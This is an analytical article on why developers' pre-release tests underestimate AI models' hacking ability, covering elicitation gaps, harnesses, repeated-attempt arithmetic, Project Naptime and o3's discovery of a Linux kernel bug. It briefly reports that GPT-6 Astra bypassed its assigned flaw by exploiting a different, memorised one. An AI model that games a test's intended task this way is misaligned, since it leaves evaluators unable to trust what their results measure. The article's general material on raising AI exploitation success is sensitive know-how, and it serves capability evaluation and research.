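# What outside discoveries of software flaws by released AI models show: surprise, better elicitation or selective reporting

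## Three explanations for what outsiders find in released models

The security researcher Sean Heelan described in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025) how he ran OpenAI's newly released model o3 a hundred times on about 12,000 lines of code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The output included a report of a serious flaw that the kernel's maintainers did not yet know about.

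The public now regularly learns what a language model can do from flaws that outsiders use it to find. A developer tests a new model for hacking skill, publishes some of the results and releases it. Security researchers and companies then try it on real software, and some of them find more than the published tests gave reason to expect. Developers and regulators have set critical thresholds, levels of capability at which they say a model needs much stronger safeguards. These thresholds do little for AI safety if nobody can tell before release that a model has crossed one.

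There are three competing explanations for the software flaws that outsiders find with released models. The model may have abilities that its developer failed to anticipate. Better tools and more attempts may have produced gains that the developer could have predicted. Or people may publish the rare successes and leave out the failures.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and harnesses

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to make it do something it should not. Many vulnerabilities are errors in handling memory. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the space it has set aside for some data. In a use-after-free, the type that o3 reported to Heelan, a program keeps using a piece of memory after giving it back. Either error can crash the program or let an attacker run their own code on the machine. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers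 do not yet know about.

An exploit is a working input or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence on one Anthropic model, warns against conflating finding a vulnerability with building an exploit for it, since a model can be much better at one than the other. Validation comes between these two steps. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models in vulnerability research, defines validation as confirming or rejecting a suspected flaw and, if it is real, producing an input or procedure that proves it.

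A model on its own only reads and writes text. The harness is the software around it that gives it tools, instructions, targets and checks. Many sources call this a "scaffold", and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) grew out of the confusion between the two words. Harnesses vary widely. Heelan's was a script that sent o3 the same code and instructions a hundred times, with no tools. When OpenAI's own experts tested GPT-6 Astra in 2026, they gave it web access, debuggers and up to 64 subagents (further copies of the model that work on parts of the job), and let it run for more than a day. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task, and it includes choosing the harness, the prompts, any further training and the number of attempts.

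### How a developer tests hacking skill before release

Developers report the tests they ran on a model in a document called a system card, usually published at release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a recent and fairly detailed example. For years the standard hacking test was the capture-the-flag task, a constructed puzzle in which the model must recover a hidden string. OpenAI retired its own set of these tasks because recent models score close to the maximum, and it now relies on benchmarks built from real vulnerabilities. One of them, ExploitBench, gives the model 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, each with a description and the official fix, and awards points for each verified step towards a full exploit.

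Astra scored 100% on the first set of tasks, but OpenAI distrusts that score. On one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and broke in through a different, published flaw that it recalled from its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second set from vulnerabilities that became public after Astra's training data ends. OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a real browser and a real operating-system kernel, and they could supervise but not give hints. Irregular, an outside security company, ran its own test suites. On one of them, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded from all these tests that Astra had reached "Critical", the company's top rating for hacking capability.

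Other developers follow much the same plan. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported five capability evaluations and outside tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI ran its tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for multi-step attacks.

Each of these numbers measures what a model did in a particular harness, with a set budget and number of attempts. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound because longer runs, other harnesses or further training could bring out more. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that leaves out how the capability was elicited is a claim about a test configuration. Outside researchers routinely change the configuration, so some difference between their results and the developer's is expected. The size and cause of that difference are disputed.

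### What would prove each explanation wrong

Capability surprise means that a model has an ability that its developer did not anticipate and that better elicitation of earlier models would not have revealed. Researchers can test the second condition by running last year's model in the harness used for the new discovery, with the same budget. If the older model finds the same flaws at a similar rate, there was no capability surprise. There was also none if the developer had predicted the ability.

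An elicitation gap is the difference between what a test measured and what the same model achieves with better elicitation. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, describe a popular set of capture-the-flag tasks on which the published success rate with OpenAI's GPT-4o was at most 40%. Their colleagues at Palisade Research then spent five weeks improving the harness and reached 92% with the same model. Sometimes it is enough to let the model use more tokens (the fragments of words that it reads and writes). AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit on each attempt rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost about $10. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of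 the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, which could move it across a threshold. An elicitation gap does not explain a given discovery if the older model gains little from the new harness, or if the newer model does just as well without it.

Selective publication is the reporting of successes without the failed attempts, false alarms and human help behind them. This explanation holds that the published case gives a poor idea of what the model usually does, even if nobody lied and the vulnerability is real. A complete record of attempts with a high success rate would refute it, and so would good results on a list of targets fixed beforehand. Lbath and colleagues grade published evidence with this worry in mind. They give the lowest grade to results reported only by a system's builder, a middle grade to reports with details a reader can check, such as named targets or logs, and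 the highest to results confirmed by an independent party. They also let a report set a level of capability on its own if it covers hundreds of results and states its denominator.

The table sets out what each explanation predicts. "Old harness" means the tools and instructions that people used with earlier models.

| Observation | Capability surprise | Elicitation gap | Selective publication |
|---|---|---|---|
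| Older model in the new harness | Finds little, even with an equal budget | Comes close to the newer model | Also succeeds now and then, given enough attempts |
| Newer model in the old harness | Still far ahead of the older model | Scores about what earlier tests led people to expect | Rare successes here too |
| Success rate over all attempts | Clearly above the older model's, attempt for attempt | Climbs with tools and budget, for both models | Very low, or missing from the report |
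| Targets nobody chose in advance | The newer model keeps its lead | The new harness keeps its lead | Results drop sharply |

The rows on older and newer models are the hardest to fill in, because few people who make a discovery rerun it with last year's model. Even with those results, it can be impossible to separate the model's contribution from the harness's. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an older model solves 5% of tasks in the old harness and 10% in the new one, while a newer model solves 10% and 40%. The new harness then adds 5 points for the older model and 30 for the newer. Most of the rise from 5% to 40% appears only when the newer model and the new harness are combined, so it can't be credited to either one alone. A similar effect occurs with inference budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), an AISI study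 of up to 12 models, found that newer models generally turn large budgets into higher scores than older ones do, so a test with a small fixed budget understates each generation by more than the last.

Tests on targets that nobody hand-picked are easier to arrange. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects. In one comparison, it gave each model a single run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points and graded the worst crash the model could cause. This kept the company from picking flattering targets afterwards, but it sells the models, so a reader may still want somebody else to repeat the comparison.

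All three explanations can apply to the same announcement. It can include a real jump in a model's ability to build exploits, a rise in discoveries that mostly reflects a larger budget, and a few examples chosen because they were impressive. Epoch AI concluded that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance at building exploits, but much less clearly one at finding vulnerabilities, because spending on the search had risen sharply at the same time.

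Whether a result is a surprise depends on whose test or forecast it is compared with. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take humans, was doubling every eight months. Its next estimate of the doubling time was about half that, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend. This doesn't show whether the models surprised the companies that built them, which rarely publish the forecasts that would settle it. Anthropic has written that it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for its hacking skills, and that they followed from general improvements in coding and reasoning. But a developer can expect a skill it did not train for, so this account doesn't show that Anthropic was surprised.

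### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. An attempt fails with chance 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with chance (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

System cards often report this kind of figure as pass@k, the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in k independent attempts. For example, OpenAI reports both pass@1 and pass@4 for a test of taking apart compiled programs, and Astra's pass@4 was 99.2%.

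Heelan's post supplies numbers for an example. Before the search that turned up the new flaw, Heelan tried several models on a kernel vulnerability that he had already found by hand. o3 found it in 8 runs out of 100, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 3, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none. Take 8% and 3% as the true rates:

| Attempts | o3 (p = 8%) | Sonnet 3.7 (p = 3%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 3% |
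| 10 | 57% | 26% |
| 100 | 99.98% | 95% |

On a single attempt, o3 is nearly three times as likely to find the flaw. After a hundred attempts, both models will almost certainly have found it, so a headline saying that each "can find" it would be true but hide this difference. A claim that an older model also finds a famous bug therefore means little without the number of attempts.

Sonnet 3.5 had no successes, so estimating its success rate requires a different calculation. If the true rate is p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound, the highest rate reasonably consistent with the failures. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With n = 100, it is about 3%, which is also the rate at which Sonnet 3.7 succeeded, so even a hundred straight failures do not firmly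 establish that Sonnet 3.5 was worse.

Tests before release often use far fewer attempts per task. McFadyen and colleagues ran five. The 3/n approximation is too crude for so small a number, but an exact calculation shows that five failures are consistent with any success rate up to 45%. If a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time, five attempts by its developer will all fail 77% of the time, while a hundred attempts by outsiders will produce at least one success 99.4% of the time. The developer can then report that the model cannot do the task, and an outsider can show that it can, without any change in the model.

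McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if at least two of the five runs solve it, so a single lucky success doesn't count. That is sensible for comparing generations of models, but it can understate the risk when the question is safety. A model that solves a task in 5% of runs would pass this bar only about 2% of the time, but it could still be useful to an attacker who can retry until it succeeds.

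This assumes that the attempts are independent and that p stays the same, but real attempts tend to violate both assumptions. The chance of success varies widely from task to task. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated attempts, one model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs on the first attempt and 56% within 250 attempts. If every bug had a 15.9% chance of being fixed on each attempt, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them. Many of the remaining bugs evidently had a chance well under 1% per attempt. Putting an average success rate into the formula therefore overstates how much repetition helps.

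Attempts also share causes of failure. A hundred runs with the same model, instructions and code can all fail because of the same misreading. A missing tool is worse, because repetition can't fix it. At one hacking competition, Petrov and Volkov's own agent solved 5 of 62 challenges, which they attributed to a harness that was not built to deal with external machines, as about two thirds of the challenges required. In that case, the 3/n bound would have described the harness more than the model. Attempts also stop being independent when a researcher reads a failed one, rewrites the instructions and tries again. This raises p as the work goes on, and a report of "20 attempts" leaves out that help.

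### Why automatic checking matters

The formula gives the chance that at least one attempt is correct, but somebody still has to identify the correct one. In Heelan's runs on the known vulnerability, there were 28 false reports and 8 correct ones, a precision (the share of reported vulnerabilities that are real) of about 22%. Heelan could sort them because he knew the answer. On new code, an expert has to spend time ruling out each false report, and reading the results of a thousand attempts may take more time than they are worth.

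*Large Language Monkeys* found that more attempts lead directly to better results when a computer can verify the answers, as with formal proofs. Without such a check, the usual ways of choosing an answer, such as a majority vote, stopped improving after several hundred attempts. Hacking results are relatively easy to verify, because a computer can detect whether a program crashed or whether the attacker's code retrieved a secret string. This is also one reason why skill at building exploits helps with finding vulnerabilities, since a working exploit shows that the suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI suspects that this partly explains Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms. Logic flaws, such as a service showing one customer another customer's records, are harder to check by machine, because nothing crashes and somebody has to know what the program was supposed to do.

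Most checks are imperfect, which limits how much extra attempts help. Suppose that one report in a thousand is real, and that a check accepts every real report and 1% of the false ones. Out of a thousand reports, about 11 pass, and one of those is real. Doubling the number of reports doubles both figures, so the share of passing reports that are real stays at about 9%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) argues more generally that a larger computing budget cannot separate true positives from false ones when the checker cannot.

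A check's error rate also changes when the model changes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that stronger models produce wrong answers that slip past a fixed check more often, and that adding more AI judges can make the problem worse if the judges share blind spots. OpenAI had a similar problem with a public benchmark for finding flaws in browser engines. The grader could not reliably determine whether a crash triggered by a model came from the intended flaw, so OpenAI added a second AI agent to investigate the cause. A precision figure for one model is therefore weak evidence about the next model's precision, even in the same harness.

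Even a perfect check of the vulnerabilities a model reports would not show how many others the model missed in the same code. Lbath and colleagues rate systems by precision for this reason. Counting misses requires a target with known flaws, which in practice means a benchmark or an old bug like Heelan's.

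## Project Naptime: the same models retested with better tools

In April 2024 Meta published a test of how well language models could exploit flaws in software, and every model it tried did badly. Two months later, two researchers at Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, retested some of those models on the same tasks with better tools. The score of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on one type of task rose from 0.05 to a perfect 1.00.

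*CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) describes the original test. Bhatt and colleagues wrote a generator that produces programs of about 100 lines, each with a planted flaw, and asked the model for an input that triggers the flaw. The programs were generated randomly, so no model could have memorised the answers. On buffer overflow tasks, a model got half a mark for writing past the end of the buffer and a full mark for putting the right value there. Most models scored 0. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states". Models that were better at coding scored higher, and they expected skill at exploitation to grow with skill at coding.

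### What the original prompt left out

Glazunov and Brand (2024), who built the Google harness and named it Project Naptime, thought the way Meta posed the tasks made them unrealistically difficult. The model received a whole source file and had to reply with a single data field containing the input for the program, without any reasoning. This was a severe restriction because a language model does much of its working in the text it writes. Overflowing a buffer by exactly the right amount takes some arithmetic, which the model had to do without writing any of it down. It also could not run the program, so it got no feedback when an answer was slightly off.

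They proposed five principles for testing models on this kind of work:

1. The model should have space to reason at length.
2. It should work in an interactive environment, where it can see what its input did and correct a near miss.
3. It should have specialised tools like those of a human researcher, such as a debugger.
4. A program should check each proposed solution automatically and with certainty.
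5. The tester should run several independent attempts, because models were very inefficient at exploring different hypotheses within one attempt.

In Naptime, the model could look up functions in the source code with a code browser, do calculations in Python and inspect the target program in a debugger as it ran. When the model reported success, a separate controller checked whether the program had crashed or met the task's other success condition. Each attempt could last up to 16 steps.

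### Separating the tools from the attempts

A comparison of Meta's published score with Naptime's best score would mix two changes, since Meta averaged single answers and Naptime's top figures came from up to 20 attempts. Glazunov and Brand avoided this by also running Meta's original prompt up to 20 times. These are their buffer overflow scores:

| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 10 attempts | Naptime, 20 attempts |
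|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, most of the gain came from the harness. Twenty attempts with the original prompt raised its score to 0.20, while a single attempt in Naptime reached 0.71. Even 0.20 overstates how well the model did with the original prompt, because every success in those runs earned only half a mark. GPT-4 Turbo had partly solved about 40% of the tasks and fully solved none. Some of these partial successes were luck, since the GPT models varied their answers more than the Gemini models did and so more often hit the narrow range of input lengths that earned half a mark. Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at about 0.50 with further attempts.

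With the original prompt, the two GPT models scored 0.19 and 0.20 after 20 attempts. In Naptime, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.00. The large gain appeared only when the stronger model had the better harness, apparently because GPT-3.5 Turbo could not make use of the tools. Glazunov and Brand suggested that smaller models struggle to complete the full sequence of requesting the source code, writing a valid script, running the target and reporting the result.

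But a single sentence in the prompt also made a large difference. Meta's prompt did not say that the task required exploiting a vulnerability, and neither did Glazunov and Brand's at first. When they added a sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72. They expected a similar improvement for GPT-3.5 Turbo but did not report one. Its near-zero gain from Naptime may therefore be partly due to a missing instruction, and is weak evidence that the model lacked the ability.

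Project Naptime did not test its other components one by one, so its results can't show how much the debugger helped and how much letting the model write out its reasoning did.

### A faulty checker and an easy way out

In the second set of tasks, which Meta called advanced memory corruption, the model had to make a program crash. Memory errors do not always cause a visible crash, so Meta's checker could miss a correct answer. Glazunov and Brand rebuilt the programs with AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects misuse of memory and stops the program. This change alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score on a single attempt without Naptime's tools, from 0.16 to 0.32. With 20 attempts, the model scored 0.42 without the tools and 0.76 with them.

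They then found that many of the generated programs had an unintended solution. A check in the code halted the program whenever it read an unexpected character, and this counted as a crash, so a model could succeed without understanding memory errors. After they removed the check and reran everything, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 0.76 to 0.55 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 0.56 to 0.39. Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell only from 0.60 to 0.58, which put it ahead of GPT-4 Turbo. The post's opening summary still gives GPT-4 Turbo's original 0.76.

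The corrected tasks also show that the benefit of tools can depend on the number of attempts. With the original prompt, GPT-4 Turbo solved 26% of the tasks in one attempt and 32% in ten, and ten more attempts added nothing, so most of the unsolved tasks were evidently out of reach for that prompt. In Naptime, it solved 32% in one attempt and 55% with repeated attempts, because the tools let it occasionally solve some tasks that it could not solve before. A test with one attempt per task would have shown only a small gain for GPT-4 Turbo and a small loss for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 27% to 22%.

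### What Naptime overturned

Naptime is a clear case of an elicitation gap, because the models were the same and the rerun of Meta's prompt gave similarly low scores. Selective publication explains little of the gap. Meta had written the tasks, and Glazunov and Brand published the weak results along with the strong ones, including a correction that weakened their own best figure. They left out the Mistral models because they could not get them to work reliably in the harness. Google sells the Gemini models, but a competitor's model produced the most striking result. Meta could have foreseen the direction of the change, if not its size, because researchers had shown by 2022 that models answer better on many tasks when they write out their reasoning.

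Meta's practical conclusion held up better than its scores. Glazunov and Brand also thought that models needed substantial progress before they could have a meaningful effect on a security researcher's daily work. Each of these puzzles contains a flaw, and the input always reaches the program in the same way. Much of real research is deciding where to look in a large system and working out what an attacker could control, and a perfect score on 100-line programs is little evidence that a model can do either.

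*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta's next report, published that August, notes that Naptime had improved on Meta's earlier scores with tools and a better harness, and leaves that approach to future work. Meta still used the original style of prompt to assess the exploitation skills of its own new model, Llama 3 405B. The model scored 22% above GPT-4 Turbo, and Meta judged that it had no breakthrough capability. That may well have been true, but the comparison was a poor way to establish it, because GPT-4 Turbo had already scored higher with better tools than with this style of prompt.

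### Opening elicitation to competitors

Naptime was the work of one expert team, and another team might have found more. Petrov and Volkov, who cite Naptime as an example of how far tests can underestimate models, opened elicitation to anyone who wanted to compete. In March 2025, they and Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests, held a 48-hour competition with 20 capture-the-flag tasks, $7,500 in prizes and about 400 registered teams, most of them human. Based on earlier tests of their own agent, they set the difficulty so that AI would solve about half the tasks.

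Four of the seven AI agents solved 19 of the 20 tasks. The agent the organisers had used to set the difficulty solved 14, so they had underestimated even their own harness. The effort behind the top scores varied widely. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their harness, another entrant spent 17 hours, and Petrov and Volkov's colleagues used the off-the-shelf coding agent Claude Code with a suitable prompt. All three solved 19, which probably reflects the test's ceiling more than the value of the extra hours.

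In a larger competition a week later, the agents were further from a perfect score. CAI solved 20 of 62 challenges and finished in the top 10% of more than 8,000 teams. The three agents from Petrov and Volkov's organisation, held back by the problem with external machines, solved 5, 3 and 2. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a paper by CAI's makers, reports that by the end of the year CAI had captured 41 of 45 flags at another contest and won $50,000. The makers have an interest in CAI's reputation, but a contest result is harder to select after the fact than an example from a company blog.

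These competitions compared whole agents, so their results don't show how much of the performance came from the model and how much from the harness. The results also depended on which teams entered. Petrov and Volkov invited nine start-ups that build AI for hacking, and none accepted, although CAI's developers volunteered. An open contest can show that a developer's estimate was too low, but a poor result may only mean that the best teams didn't enter.

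### Varying the harness and the model separately

By 2026 several groups had tested multiple models in each of several set-ups, a comparison the competitions could not make. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) scanned about 150 source files from a real product, a gateway that passes requests to language models. The vulnerabilities were not public at the time, so no model could have read about them in training. Their open-source harness, DeepSec, picks out suspicious files and has the model investigate them, then recheck its own reports. Further reviews and working demonstrations then confirmed or rejected the remaining reports.

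The main comparison used four models of very different strength and varied only what each model was shown while investigating. The simplest condition was a short prompt asking for vulnerabilities. The second was a detailed prompt with a table of vulnerability types and advice on avoiding false alarms. Six others added information about the code to the detailed prompt. The researchers chose one of these six in advance as their main test. It added a map, made with the analysis tool CodeQL, of which functions call each other and where outside data enters. The results table gives the average number of confirmed vulnerabilities over two runs.

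| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and code map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |

The gain shrinks as the models get stronger, from 96% for Gemma to 38% for GLM, 20% for Composer and zero for GPT-5.5. Weighting the findings by severity changes these figures only slightly, to 86%, 36%, 20% and 2%.

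The middle column complicates the pattern. The detailed prompt alone more than doubled GLM's findings, and adding the code map to it helped only Gemma. But the share of GLM's reports that reviewers rejected or could not resolve also rose, from 13% to 28%. The jump in findings is hard to attribute to the prompt, because Galea Curmi and Wilde took the prompt-only runs from a separate experiment. For GLM, these runs cost about $71 each, against $13 to $24 in every other condition. The six conditions with added information used the same detailed prompt but had neither the high cost nor the high yield. GLM may have worked much longer in the prompt-only runs.

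With only two runs per condition, the results are also noisy. GLM's average gain was 38%, but its findings fell from 36 to 29 in the first run and rose from 25 to 55 in the second. The results for the weakest and strongest models are steadier. Gemma found more with the code map in both runs. GPT-5.5's averages across all eight conditions ranged from 77.5 to 91, a spread of 13.5. That is less than the difference of 16 between its two runs with the short prompt, in which it found 88 and 72.

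However, Galea Curmi and Wilde gave GPT-5.5 a capable harness from the start, so its near-zero gain reflects only the effect of better instructions and extra information. Even with the short prompt, the model worked inside Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, and could move around the code and reason at length. GPT-4 Turbo, by contrast, went from no tools at all to a full set in 2024.

They also tried the code map on 21 known flaws in C and C++ programs. All four models improved, but only by one or two flaws each. This supports the idea that the map helps, but provides very little evidence of how much.

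### The effect of feedback alone

Naptime's second principle was that a model should see the effect of what it tries. In *SWE-Test*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the value of such feedback on its own. They chose 60 hard-to-reach points in 16 real C and C++ programs and asked models to construct, for each point, an input that would make the program reach it. In one version of the test the model had only the source code, while in the other it could also check how close its latest input had come. Everything else stayed the same, including the harness, Claude Code. Five of the seven models were also tested with feedback in a second harness, Terminus 2.

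| Model | Claude Code, no feedback | Claude Code, feedback | Terminus 2, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 50.0% | 55.0% | not tested |
| GLM-5.2 | 26.7% | 41.7% | 10.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 25.0% | 35.0% | not tested |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 15.0% | 30.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.3% | 35.0% | 20.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 8.3% | 35.0% | 3.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.7% | 23.3% | 1.7% |

On average, feedback raised the success rate from 19.3% to 36.4%. Qwen3.8-Max, the strongest model without feedback, gained 5 percentage points, or three tasks, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained almost 27 points. Feedback also changed the order of the models. Kimi-K3 solved three times as many tasks as the older Kimi-K2.6 without feedback, but the two tied when given feedback. Whether the newer Kimi model appears to be a large advance therefore depends on which version of the test was run.

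The choice of harness mattered even more for some models. Kimi-K2.6 solved 35% of the tasks in Claude Code, which Anthropic built for its own models. It solved 16.7% in Kimi Code, its own developer's harness, and 3.7% in Terminus 2. Shi and colleagues found the same order for Qwen3.7-Max. Greater activity does not explain the difference, since Kimi-K2.6 typically made about three and a half times as many tool calls in Terminus 2 as in Kimi Code. A developer that tests a model only in its own harness may considerably underestimate what the model can do.

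Each model had one attempt per task, and some of the Terminus 2 figures leave out runs that produced no valid score. Reaching a point in a program is also only one part of finding a vulnerability. All seven models came from Chinese developers, so the results do not directly cover the American models behind most of the best-known discoveries.

### Where the harness matters less

On ordinary programming tasks, the choice between good harnesses can make very little difference. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compares three harnesses on seven models, with repeated runs to show how much scores vary by chance. Averaged over the models, no harness beat another on the harder set of tasks. On a larger set, eight of the twelve differences for single models were within 5 points. The paper also cites two studies in which scores differed by 24 and 27 points between harnesses, so the size of the difference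 depends heavily on which harnesses and tasks a study includes. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which covers 66 combinations across several kinds of agent task, reports that both the ranking of models and the best harness change with the setting. The deciding factor was often whether the harness returned errors in a form the model could use.

The choice of model still matters a lot when the harness is fixed. In *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026), Snyk, a company that sells code-scanning tools, gave two Anthropic models the same prompt in Claude Code. Opus 5 found 14 vulnerabilities that the smaller Sonnet 5 missed, and missed 2 that Sonnet 5 found. In another comparison, which Snyk ran only once, replacing Claude Code's built-in security prompt raised the number of vulnerabilities found from 83 to 93 out of 105, at about two thirds of the cost.

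### Why no single correction fits

Naptime's results show that there is no standard factor by which a developer can multiply a new model's score in a simple harness to allow for better elicitation. On a single attempt at the buffer overflow tasks, Naptime's tools multiplied GPT-4 Turbo's score by about 35. The same factor would predict a score of about 0.35 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it scored 0.04.

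*Beyond the Model* (2026), a study of software engineering agents, proposes that mid-strength models gain the most from a complex harness, because very weak models cannot operate it and very strong ones solve many tasks without it. This fits GPT-3.5 Turbo's failure in Naptime and the finding that extra guidance made little difference to GPT-5.5. But which models gain the most also depends on the difficulty of the task, since a model that needs no help with 100-line puzzles may need a great deal with a browser.

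Larger budgets can reverse the pattern, because newer models gain more from them than older ones. In AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), the best models could reliably complete hacking tasks that take a human roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and roughly 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. The higher limit also made the past year's progress look about 60% faster. This is probably because hints and maps supply something a weak model lacks, while a long run helps only a model that can keep track of its work and recover from mistakes. A strong model can therefore gain almost nothing from better prompts but a great deal from a larger budget.

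McFadyen and colleagues ran every model in a similar plain harness, which makes generations comparable, but they describe the results as a lower bound on what each model can do. Tuning the harness to each model would bring the results closer to its real limit, but then both the model and the harness would change from one result to the next. AISI acknowledges that it cannot tell precisely from its budget experiments how much of a result comes from the harness and how much from the model. To estimate how far a new model's score falls below its limit, a developer has to test that model with more than one harness and with budgets large enough that the score stops rising.

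## OpenAI's o3 and the Linux kernel bug: what repeated runs reveal

In his May 2025 experiment, Heelan used almost no harness and simply sent o3 text through OpenAI's API. Unlike the models in Meta's original test, o3 could reason at length before answering, but it could not run the code, search it or check a guess.

Heelan had been auditing ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network, by hand and had already found several bugs. When OpenAI released o3, he used one of them as a test. The bug was a use-after-free in the code that authenticates users, and he thought he could explain it to a colleague in ten minutes.

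### What Heelan supplied

Heelan wanted to know how well o3 would find bugs for an automated scanner, so he selected the code by a rule that a program could follow. He included the code for the command that contained the bug, the functions it calls directly or indirectly, up to three calls deep, and the routines that receive a request and choose how to handle it. This came to about 3,300 lines. The rule still depended on already knowing the bug, because he chose a depth of three to make sure that o3 had all the code it needed to identify it.

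He told o3 to look for use-after-free vulnerabilities and gave it a short description of ksmbd, its structure and the attackers it has to withstand. He also urged it to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. He had not tested whether any of this helped, and compared writing the prompt to saying a prayer.

Heelan then had to tell the true reports from the false ones. In *I used o3 to find a remote zeroday*, a Hacker News discussion of the post, one reader pointed out that he knew this code very well and so was well placed to do this. Someone new to ksmbd could have run the same script and dismissed the report of the real bug.

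### What came back

On the 3,300 lines, o3 found the known bug in 8 runs, concluded that the code had no bug in 66, and produced 28 false reports. Those figures add up to 102, though there were only 100 runs, and he does not explain the difference. He seems to have counted the misses by run and the false alarms by report, so a couple of runs may have contained more than one report. It could also be a mistake. The difference has little effect on the precision, which would rise only from 22% to 24% with 26 false reports instead of 28.

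Heelan then gave o3 the code for every command at once, about 12,000 lines. A scanner that works this way is simpler to build, and he no longer had to choose the command with the bug in it. o3 found the known bug in only one of 100 runs, but among the other outputs Heelan came across a report of a second use-after-free he had not known about, in the code for logging off. Spotting it requires following how two simultaneous connections share the same data. The flaw could crash the kernel or let an attacker run code there. It was real, as shown by the kernel fixes linked from *CVE-2025-37899*, its entry in the database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

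For these longer runs, Heelan gives only a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1 to 50, with no breakdown of misses and false alarms. That ratio would fit two true reports, one for each bug, in a hundred runs. He does not say outright how many runs reported the new bug. Willison (2025), a programmer whose tool Heelan used to send the prompts, summarised the post as saying that o3 found the new bug in one run out of 100, but the post gives that figure for the known bug.

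Heelan also learned from the report of the new bug that his own proposed fix for the old one was inadequate, because a second connection could still reach the freed memory. He had used this property of the protocol in a previous discovery, but hadn't thought of it when he proposed the fix. When he went back to o3's earlier reports, he found that o3 had made the same mistake in some and avoided it in others.

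### What a hundred runs can and cannot settle

Heelan changed nothing between runs, so the formula for repeated attempts fits his experiment better than it fits most others. The table applies it to a test of ten runs. The third column gives the range of true success rates consistent with each count at the 95% level.

| Test | Successes in 100 runs | Plausible true rate | Chance that ten runs all miss |
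|---|---|---|---|
| o3, 3,300 lines | 8 | 3.5% to 15% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, 3,300 lines | 3 | 0.6% to 8.5% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3,300 lines | 0 | 0% to 3% | at least 74% |
| o3, known bug in 12,000 lines | 1 | 0.03% to 5.4% | 90% |

The last column treats the observed rate as the true rate, except for Sonnet 3.5, where it uses the top of the range. If one run in a hundred reported the new bug, the last row also applies to that bug, and even another hundred runs would have had a 37% chance of missing it.

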